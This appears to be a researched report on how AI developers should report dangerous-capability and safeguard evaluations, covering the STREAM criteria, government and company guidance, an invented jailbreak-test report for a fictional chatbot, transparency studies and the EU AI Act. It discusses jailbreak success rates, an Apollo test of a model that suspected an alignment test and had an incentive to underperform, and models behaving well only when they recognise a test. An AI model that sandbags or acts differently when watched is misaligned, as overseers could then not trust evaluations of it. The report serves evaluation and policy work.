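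**Elicitation (3 criteria).** The report must identify the model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers used. It must also describe any attempts to get around the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards, partly because the results can be surprising. On two tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them, possibly because training the version without safeguards not to refuse also made it less capable.

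**Results (3 criteria).** Developers must publish a suitable summary of the scores, a measure of uncertainty, and any results from other test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful summaries, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than the average. The maximum tends to rise with the number of runs, so readers also need to know how many runs there were.

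**Baselines (5 criteria).** Readers can't interpret a score of 60% without knowing how people do on the same test. The report should describe the human participants, their scores, and the time, tools and pay they received. Experts who are badly paid or rushed may do poorly, which would make the model look more dangerous. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison, such as an earlier model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, every comparison with an earlier model will look reassuring even as the danger grows.

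**Interpretation (5 criteria).** The developer must state its conclusion about the risk, how that conclusion affected its decisions, and what evidence would have changed its mind. It must also forecast how performance might improve over the next three to six months (and 12 to 24 months if it will release the model's weights), report how long its staff had to study the results before release, and describe any serious disagreements.

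These last criteria address a common complaint. The June 2025 post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even when the scores seem high. Readers need the explanation because a score doesn't determine the right decision. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests aren't strong evidence that language models can help amateurs make bioweapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in tightening its precautions.

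### How STREAM scores a report

Each criterion has a minimum and a list of further details. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or standard error. The further details are the number of runs and an interval given in text or a clearly labelled figure, so that readers don't have to estimate it from the length of a bar.

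McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise a report only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. No test has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives to each other. By my count, a multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20.

The information must also be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's paper includes human scores, a developer gets no credit for them unless the model report repeats them. This makes reports longer, but readers don't have to search for missing information.

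Developers must report some details only "where applicable", such as problems that came up while people were taking the test. An outsider usually can't tell whether a developer left these out because nothing went wrong or because something did. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions may not affect the score.

STREAM doesn't assess whether the test was good, whether the developer interpreted it correctly, or whether the model is safe. The first version doesn't fully cover red-teaming or human uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people with a task). Many of its criteria would still be useful for both.

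### Government guidance

NIST released its draft guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version, and in July the International Network's guide still linked to the draft.

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations argue that the draft doesn't do enough to reveal harm to particular groups. They ask for results broken down by characteristics such as race, sex and disability. When the alliance tested whether language models steered homebuyers towards different areas by race, its automated scoring missed invented answers and faulty prompts that people found by reading the raw data.

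*Best Practice*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automated tests of what models can do. It does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results. It excludes even automated tests of refusals, so it wouldn't apply to Hearth's 3% claim.

It is more useful for capability tests. It advises testers to use the same grading rules for every model, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find the most each model can do. Testers should record every change they make to the prompts or grading rules, why they made it and how it affected the score. Readers could then see whether a developer tried 40 prompts on its own model and one on a rival's. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026),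 the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, covers every kind of evaluation. The institute wants evaluators to disclose, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest, and to disclose more when the system is more dangerous.

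The institute illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score is 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models perform equally well. If both answered the same questions, the evaluator should report an interval for the difference between their scores, based on the questions that only one of them got right.

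### What developers recommend

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing: that a model has a capability, that its safeguards work, or that one model does better than another. It recommends a standardised harness for comparisons and the strongest credible harness for capability tests.

OpenAI also wants reports to give the budget, meaning the number of attempts and the time, tokens and money spent. In one cybersecurity test by UK AISI, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top limit. A report should describe a score obtained under such a limit as a lower bound on the model's capability. The cost of each success can be more informative than the success rate. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and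 each attempt costs $20, a success would cost a criminal about $1,000 on average, which is cheap if it gives access to a bank.

The playbook also asks evaluators to report how they checked for cheating, contamination, faulty questions, refusals and deliberate underperformance. In one test by Apollo, a third-party evaluator, GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores might block its release, but it still answered correctly. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and, in 52% of the samples, found signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a version of the test without that incentive. Readers who saw only the scores would have trusted the result too much.

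OpenAI has an interest in how people test its models. In its playbook, it asks people who evaluate its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable for a capability test, because criminals can use Codex too. It is less reasonable for ranking companies if the models of OpenAI's rivals have to use a generic harness. The playbook leaves open how to test a model's tendencies.

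Anthropic published its recommendations on 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists its three priorities as defining beforehand what the test measures, checking AI graders against people, and reporting uncertainty. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants evaluators to document the configuration.

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* adds that Anthropic recommends simulated conversations in which a model fails if it gives even one inappropriate response. Reports on such tests need to state how long the conversations were, because each extra turn is another chance to fail. Anthropic also separates tests that observe a model's behaviour from tests of whether a change caused that behaviour. If Hearth credits its new filter with stopping attacks, it should test the same model with and without the filter.

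Anthropic's separate guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, asks for results on both harmful responses and unnecessary refusals at each level of severity. It suggests at least 1,000 items for simple tests and 100 for complex conversations. By the rule of three, 100 independent conversations without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3%, so 100 is too few for a rare and severe harm.

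### Where the recommendations differ

STREAM, the Canadian guidance and OpenAI's playbook all ask evaluators to explain what the test is for, describe the tasks and scoring, and identify the system tested. They also allow evaluators to withhold dangerous details, but they differ on much of the rest.

| | STREAM | Canadian guidance | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | Chemical and biological capability benchmarks | All kinds | Capability, safeguards and comparisons |
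| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | Yes, for almost all tests | Not on its final list |
| Attempts, time and cost | Limits on computing, for full credit | Only general settings | Yes, in detail |
| Checks for cheating and test awareness | No separate criterion | No | Yes |
| Evaluator's ties to the developer | Only for question writers and graders | Yes | No |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Yes | No | No |

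STREAM and OpenAI's list differ partly because they are meant for different users. STREAM is mainly for developers, who decide whether to release a model and can explain what would have changed that decision. OpenAI wrote for outside evaluators, who usually don't make release decisions. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI's final list leaves out statistical uncertainty, which matters whoever runs the test.

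None of the three calls for a separate result for each kind of harm, so a developer could follow them all and still publish an average that hides frequent failures on weapons. They also don't directly call for the number of model variants the developer tested before choosing one to report. A shared standard should include both.

### Who ran the test?

A report should also describe the evaluator. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Staufer and others for "audit cards", which record the circumstances of an evaluation, including the evaluator's computing resources, its access to data, and whether anyone reviewed its work. A clean result from a team with two days and no access to the model's internals is weaker evidence than one from a team with two months and full access, even if both ran the same test.

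The conflict-of-interest disclosure in the Canadian request would fit naturally on an audit card. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators work without uniform rules, have less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest. If the card shows that a developer chose and paid the evaluator, readers can look for confirmation of the results elsewhere, though the conflict remains.

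### A full report of the 3% result

Hearth could replace its one-line claim with the following short report. All the details are invented.

> We tested whether people without technical skills could use public jailbreaks to get criminal instructions from HearthChat 3.1. We wrote 400 requests in English, 100 each about weapons, fraud, burglary and stalking, and disguised each one in ten ways. We tried each disguised request once, in a new chat. For the one-attempt results, we picked one of the ten disguises at random beforehand. We used the version we planned to release, with its default settings, and tested it with the output filter on and off. An AI model from another company graded the responses, counting an attack as successful if the response contained instructions a criminal could use.

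| Condition | Requests with a successful attack | Rate (95% interval) | Weapons requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, filter on | 12 of 400 | 3.0% (1.7% to 5.2%) | 9 of 100 |
| Ten attempts, filter on | 48 of 400 | 12.0% (9.2% to 15.6%) | 24 of 100 |
| One attempt, filter off | 60 of 400 | 15.0% (11.8% to 18.8%) | 25 of 100 |
| Ten attempts, filter off | 140 of 400 | 35.0% (30.5% to 39.8%) | 52 of 100 |

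> In the one-attempt test with the filter on, attacks also succeeded twice on fraud, once on burglary and never on stalking. To check the grader, two people read the 12 responses it had flagged and a random 97 of the 388 it had passed, without seeing its verdicts. They judged 10 of the 12 and 1 of the 97 to be successful attacks. With the filter on, HearthChat refused 30 of 200 harmless requests with similar wording (15%). We didn't test longer conversations, other languages or skilled attackers, who would probably succeed more often. Before the test, we decided to postpone the release if more than 5% of weapons requests succeeded within ten attempts with the filter on. 24% succeeded, so we have postponed the release. One of our four testers wanted to release the model with a stricter filter, but we will test that filter first. The testers are Hearth employees and had eight days to study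 the results. We gave the weapons requests and the successful jailbreaks to Fennel Lab instead of publishing them, because publication could help criminals. We paid for its review but could not edit its statement: "We read all 100 weapons requests and judged that 92 sought information that could help someone build a weapon. We did not rerun the test."

The original 3% was accurate, but it was the lowest of the four overall rates. It averaged a 9% rate on weapons with a 1% rate on the other three hazards, and it was measured with only one attempt per request. The rates without the filter show how much Hearth depends on it. A criminal who got around the filter would succeed on about half of the weapons requests within ten attempts at each.

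The grader check adds uncertainty that the intervals in the table don't include. The reviewers read a quarter of the responses the grader passed and found one missed attack, which suggests about four misses in total. Adding the ten confirmed successes gives 14 successful attacks, a rate of 3.5%. But the sample is so small that there could have been nearly 20 misses, which would put the true rate above 7%. Hearth should have people read more of the responses the grader passed.

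The report is only a few hundred words long. Even if Hearth adapted the STREAM criteria to a safeguard test, the report wouldn't meet all of them, because it doesn't name the grading model, quote that model's instructions or forecast future performance. But when McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria, so length isn't a good reason to leave them out.

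### Withholding dangerous details

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some material private. A list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and detailed questions about pathogens could help someone make a weapon. Published test questions can also end up in models' training data, which contaminates the benchmark.

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The developer should withhold as little as possible. The Canadian institute recommends describing how a secret dataset was created and checked, perhaps with artificial examples. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices suggests publishing some prompts and hiding the rest, so that outsiders can judge the quality of the published ones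 but developers can't train on the whole test. The Canadian institute thinks a large share must stay hidden, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

A report can also have different versions for different readers. The Canadian guidance distinguishes between the developer, trusted bodies such as governments, and the public. The developer needs the details of a successful attack to fix the weakness. Hearth's public report could give the number of successful jailbreaks, while Fennel Lab and Hearth's engineers see the jailbreaks themselves.

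Readers still can't rerun the test or check the hidden questions for mistakes, which are common even in popular benchmarks, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. They have to trust the third party, and STREAM doesn't specify in detail what the third party's statement must contain. A statement that only confirmed receipt of the files would be almost useless. Fennel Lab's statement is better because it describes what the lab read, what it concluded and what it didn't check. Readers can work out that up to eight of the weapons requests may have been harmless, but not whether those requests were among the 24 that succeeded.

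Dangerous information is also hard to separate from trade secrets. McCaslin and colleagues don't require developers to publish proprietary methods, and OpenAI's list makes an exception for confidentiality as well as security. But Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that information a company considers valuable property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which has led to disputes over redactions. A report should therefore give the reason for each omission, so that readers can tell whether the developer withheld the information for public safety or for commercial reasons.

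A statement is also weaker evidence if the developer can block it, because a favourable statement may only mean that the unfavourable ones never appeared. According to Reuters, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question the redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access need its approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The report should therefore state whether the developer had to approve the statement. Hearth should also name Fennel Lab before the review starts, so that people will notice if no statement follows.

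## Do reporting standards change what people report?

Developers don't have to follow STREAM. To find out whether such a standard changes what they report, researchers would have to compare reports written under it with similar reports written without it, and nobody appears to have done this for AI. Studies of AI developers show what they disclose and leave out, but the better evidence on cause and effect comes from medicine.

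### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies have since replaced these models. They published the reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so the study provides a baseline but can't show whether the standard had any effect.

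For each benchmark, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the developer had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down their reasons. Only one researcher did this for the Gemini report. All three then met to resolve disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and asked the companies' safety teams for comments before finalising the results.

| Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
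|---|---|---|
| o3, laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. Across all the tests, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one developer, and eight of those were fully met. (STREAM has 28 criteria, but the researchers seem to have counted alternatives only once here.) A developer that copied its rivals' best practices could therefore have written a much better report than any of the three.

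Companies reported results inconsistently, for example on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

Some of the omissions affected what readers would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of its other models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had faced a harder format on the virology test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. The test's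 creators later recommended a harder version, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% on it while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed that recommendation when it wrote its report, but a reader of the report would have thought that o3 was no more capable than o1.

None of the developers met the other seven criteria. They gave no sample questions from these tests, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete description of the results that would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private 33-question test on bioweapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the answers were simple facts or detailed plans.

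All three researchers helped write STREAM, which gives them an interest in showing that it reveals important gaps. They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their verdicts, and they published their reasoning so that others can check it. Their choice of reports probably makes the industry look better than it was, because they picked companies that already disclosed a lot. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to assess.

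### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research group FAR.AI, checked whether developers had tested their models both before and after adding safeguards. Of the six companies covered, only OpenAI had reported both kinds of result, for o1:

- Anthropic reported the capabilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but didn't define the term or report results with safeguards.
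- Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.
- Meta said that it had found no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users from Llama 3.1, and gave few details.
- Alibaba reported basic tests of Qwen-2.5 with safeguards.
- DeepSeek reported no safety tests of R1.

These models were already old when the post appeared in July 2025. OpenAI had also published a system card for o3 that April, though the post says it had not.

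A small experiment shows why readers need both results. Bowen and colleagues gave four models a test of chemistry knowledge, then turned its questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70% to 75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. A report covering only knowledge would have made the two look equally risky. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the knowledge questions right, so a failure of its safeguards would probably have mattered less than a failure of o1's. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they chose knowledge questions mild enough not to trigger refusals.

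### Have reports improved since?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades developers on their safety practices. Its grading sheets summarise what each company has disclosed about dangerous capabilities. This table compares the institute's 2025 sheet with the one in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Biological and chemical tests, 2025 | Biological and chemical tests, 2026 |
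|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: more than ten evaluations, with human and AI comparisons | Claude Opus 4.7: expert red-teaming and four other kinds of test |
| OpenAI | o3: four tests, with human and AI comparisons | GPT-5.5: seven tests and two outside evaluations |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: three public benchmarks and expert assessments | Gemini 3.1 Pro: benchmarks, red-teaming and early results of a laboratory trial |
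| Meta | Llama 4: mentions tests, but gives no scores | Muse Spark: scores, and risk levels before and after safeguards |
| xAI | Grok 3: nothing | Grok 4.1: scores with human comparisons, but no risk level |
| DeepSeek | R1: nothing | V4: nothing |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM-4: nothing | GLM-5: no details |
| Alibaba | Not covered | Qwen 3.5 Max: nothing |
| Mistral | Not covered | Mistral Large 3: nothing |

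Meta and xAI have improved the most. Meta gave no scores in 2025. It now discloses that Muse Spark without safeguards meets the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers, and says that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

The best reports also contain more of the details listed in STREAM. OpenAI reports that one test of GPT-5.5 used 52 protocols with three questions each, that the human comparison group was 12 people with PhDs, and that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. For its cybersecurity tests of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gives the number of attempts and some of the model's settings.

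Google DeepMind's entry is less impressive than it looks, because much of its information comes from a separate report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro and wouldn't count under STREAM.

This comparison can't show that STREAM caused any of the improvements. Developers had other reasons to disclose more, including new laws in California and elsewhere and the growing danger of their models. The grading sheets are also less precise than STREAM. In the 2025 sheet, the Gemini 2.5 Pro report gets credit for human comparisons in its biological tests, while Reed and colleagues found none for its benchmarks. To measure the change properly, someone would need to code the 2026 reports with the same 28 criteria, preferably a team with no part in writing them.

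The Future of Life Institute's grades are weak evidence about disclosure alone. Its reviewers gave no company more than a C+ for risk assessment in 2026, but that grade combines what a company discloses with how well it tests, and each reviewer decided how to weight the two. The institute also has to assume that the companies' reports are true, because it can't verify them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, warns that a high score for completeness wouldn't prove that the tests were rigorous.

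### What happens when someone asks

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes/no indicators, covering everything from training data to policies for users. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers. Here are the indicators closest to a safety evaluation:

| What the developer disclosed | Developers out of 13 |
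|---|---|
| Tests of capabilities, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Tests of risks, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to test risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The four developers that reported risk tests were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google isn't among them, even though it published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its absence may be because the indicator requires developers to publish the results when they release the model.

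The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this doesn't mean companies disclosed that much less. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. They also added companies with low scores, such as xAI. Individual cases are better evidence of decline. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

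The index's earlier editions are better evidence of whether a standard can change behaviour. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 on the same 100 indicators. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit a report covering every indicator. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The two editions covered different sets of companies, which may explain some of the rise, but every company assessed in both years disclosed something new.

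The effect depended on whether companies were willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

### Evidence from medicine

Medical journals publish enough papers for researchers to test a reporting rule in a randomised trial. The IICARus trial tested a checklist based on ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal experiments. Hair, Macleod and colleagues described the trial in 2019 in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*.

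Researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE into two groups. The journal asked for a completed checklist with 845 of them and handled the other 844 as usual. Editors and peer reviewers didn't know which group a manuscript was in. Trained assessors then checked the accepted papers against the reporting guideline, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the other.

The main outcome was the share of papers that complied with the whole guideline, and it was zero in both groups. This is a very strict test, since a paper that improved on most points would still fail. But among the individual parts of the guideline, the only clear improvement was in describing how the animals were housed and cared for, which 74.1% of papers in the checklist group did adequately, compared with 52.1% in the other group. Authors can usually copy these details from laboratory records, and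 the details rarely cast doubt on a study's conclusions, whereas admitting that nobody randomised the animals gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper.

The results for CONSORT, the guideline for clinical trials, look better but are less reliable. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Most of the comparisons were between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that didn't. Papers in endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 outcomes, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. The largest difference was in the share of papers that adequately explained how staff were kept from predicting which treatment the next patient would get, which was 45% in endorsing journals and 22% elsewhere.

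Endorsement may not have caused these differences. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors and attract better researchers, and few of the evaluations adjusted for such factors. Some of the reviewers had helped create CONSORT, just as Reed and colleagues had helped create STREAM. Any effect of endorsement was also limited, since more than half of the papers in endorsing journals still left out the explanation.

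In a randomised trial at the journal BMJ Open, a reporting specialist checked papers against key CONSORT items and asked the authors for whatever was missing. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues reported in 2020 that papers became more complete with this stronger measure. The trial was far smaller than IICARus, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But it suggests that the results at PLOS ONE were weak partly because authors were asked to fill in a form and no one followed up on their answers.

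Legal duties don't guarantee compliance either, at least when the regulator doesn't enforce them. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public register, usually within a year of finishing the main measurements. In a 2020 Lancet study, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials with results due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (41%), and for 2,686 (64%) by the end of the study. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for continued violations, but it had not fined anyone by then. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. Compliance may have changed since these figures were collected.

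### Why people leave things out

These omissions may occur because nobody is checking, because people don't understand what the standard requires, or because disclosure would be against their interests.

A lack of checking best explains the omissions that would have been easy to fix. Google DeepMind could have copied the human scores from published papers, and Reed and colleagues point out that a developer could do the same with the number of questions in a benchmark. Neither detail helps an attacker or reveals a trade secret. The two journal trials also support this explanation, as does the new information that companies published when the index's researchers asked for it. Publicity alone seems to be a weaker incentive than checking, because Meta's and OpenAI's scores on the index were still low after two earlier public rankings.

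The evidence that ambiguity is a major cause is weaker. The IICARus team had to turn the ARRIVE guideline into 108 questions before they could score papers consistently, which suggests that authors would also have had trouble interpreting it. STREAM's requirement for "sufficient detail" about elicitation can also be read in different ways. But two scorers for the transparency index, working separately, agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 verdicts. All three developers also left out a sample question, although that request is hard to misunderstand.

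The more likely reason for that omission is that disclosure can hurt developers. They have security and commercial reasons to withhold some details, but these don't justify leaving out every example, since OpenAI had already published redacted questions in 2024. The harm from reporting bad news is harder to avoid. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the product, while results on risks could expose the companies to lawsuits. This would explain why 12 developers reported capability tests and only four reported tests of risks.

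The downsides of disclosure also differ between companies. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the researchers conclude that transparency depends largely on how much a company values it. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business, but disclosure may be riskier for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models are more dangerous and whose methods competitors are more eager to copy.

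Checking would probably be enough to get developers to include question counts, human scores and confidence intervals. It would probably be less effective for elicitation details and unfavourable results, because a developer may choose to withhold those even if it knows someone will notice.

The medical evidence applies only partly to AI. A journal can refuse to publish an incomplete paper, and most researchers need publications for their careers. An AI developer publishes its report on its own website, where no editor can reject it. Checking reports without the power to reject them may therefore achieve less than checking did at BMJ Open.

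On the other hand, checking AI model reports would be much easier than checking journal manuscripts. PLOS ONE received 1,689 manuscripts on animal research for the IICARus trial alone, while three people assessed every chemical and biological benchmark in three leading model reports. The size of AI developers may also help. In the Lancet study, sponsors that ran many trials were far more likely to post results on time than those that ran few, perhaps because they had staff for the job. Large AI developers can afford such staff, so the work of filling in a checklist is not a good reason for them to skip it.

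There are too few large developers for a trial like IICARus, but researchers could instead randomise which benchmarks in each model report get checked. For example, if a developer planned to report 12 benchmarks, an outside checker could give feedback on the drafts for six of them, chosen at random. The developer might apply the advice to the other six too, which would make the checks look less effective than they were.

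## What do laws and government agreements require?

Governments can now fine AI developers over what they test and disclose. As of early December 2026, the EU and three US states have laws on how developers of the most advanced models handle severe risks. A law can require a developer to test its model, test it in a particular way, publish the results, or let outsiders audit the work. A developer can have any one of these duties without the others.

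The state laws work mainly through a "framework", which is the developer's own written plan for managing catastrophic risks.

| | Must developers test? | Must they use a set method? | Must they publish? | Must outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | "State of the art" methods, which it doesn't name | Not their safety results | No, but the regulator can run its own evaluation |
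| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | General requirements on quality | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | As their own frameworks provide | No | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As their own frameworks provide | No | The same, plus audit results | Yes, from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | No | No | No | Only if they volunteer |

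### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's strictest testing duty applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", attack them to look for weaknesses, and document the results. The duty has applied since August 2025, but Article 55 doesn't specify any protocols or tools, so a company can't tell from it whether a particular test is good enough.

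The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies some of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted the Code. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

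Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed the Code. Meta must still comply with Article 55, and it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the Code's own terms, even a signatory that follows it does not have conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

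### What goes into a Model Report

A company that follows the chapter must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it should behave, including its system prompt;
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
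- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and a comparison with human scores where applicable;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's capabilities fully drawn out;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any.

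This would fix some of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the model reports of 2025, such as the lack of sample questions. But the Model Report goes to the AI Office and might not be made public. The company must provide it by the time it places the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company promptly sends its reasons for proceeding. For its most capable models, the company must normally send an update every six months.

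The company only has to publish a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can also remove sensitive commercial information. The company could therefore give the AI Office an excellent report while telling the public less than STREAM requires.

### Three kinds of rigour

Under Appendix 3 of the chapter, evaluations must have three qualities, which Samwald and colleagues define in a glossary.

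**Internal validity** means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting, with no flaws in the method that could undermine them. A company might show this with large samples, tests of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions, or proof that it kept the test items out of the training data.

**External validity** means that the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company might document how the test differs from real use.

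**Reproducibility** means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company might give these to the AI Office or have an independent party repeat the test.

If HearthChat behaved well only because it recognised a test, the result could be perfectly reproducible and still have no external validity.

Appendix 3 also requires testers to try at least as hard to draw out (elicit) a model's capabilities as the relevant criminals could. Testers must have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company has searched properly and found none, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process.

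That last exemption gives benchmark scores a direct legal effect. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the older one on every relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". Suppose the new model's long-run accuracy on dangerous questions is 65% and the older one's is 60%. If each takes a separate set of 200 questions, the new model will score no higher than the old one about 16% of the time by chance. Using several benchmarks makes such a mistake less likely. The company must also allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors and have no other reason to expect more danger. But the Code sets no number for "negligible", and a company that wants to avoid outside tests has a reason to test its new model in ways that don't bring out its full abilities.

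### What has the Commission done so far?

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

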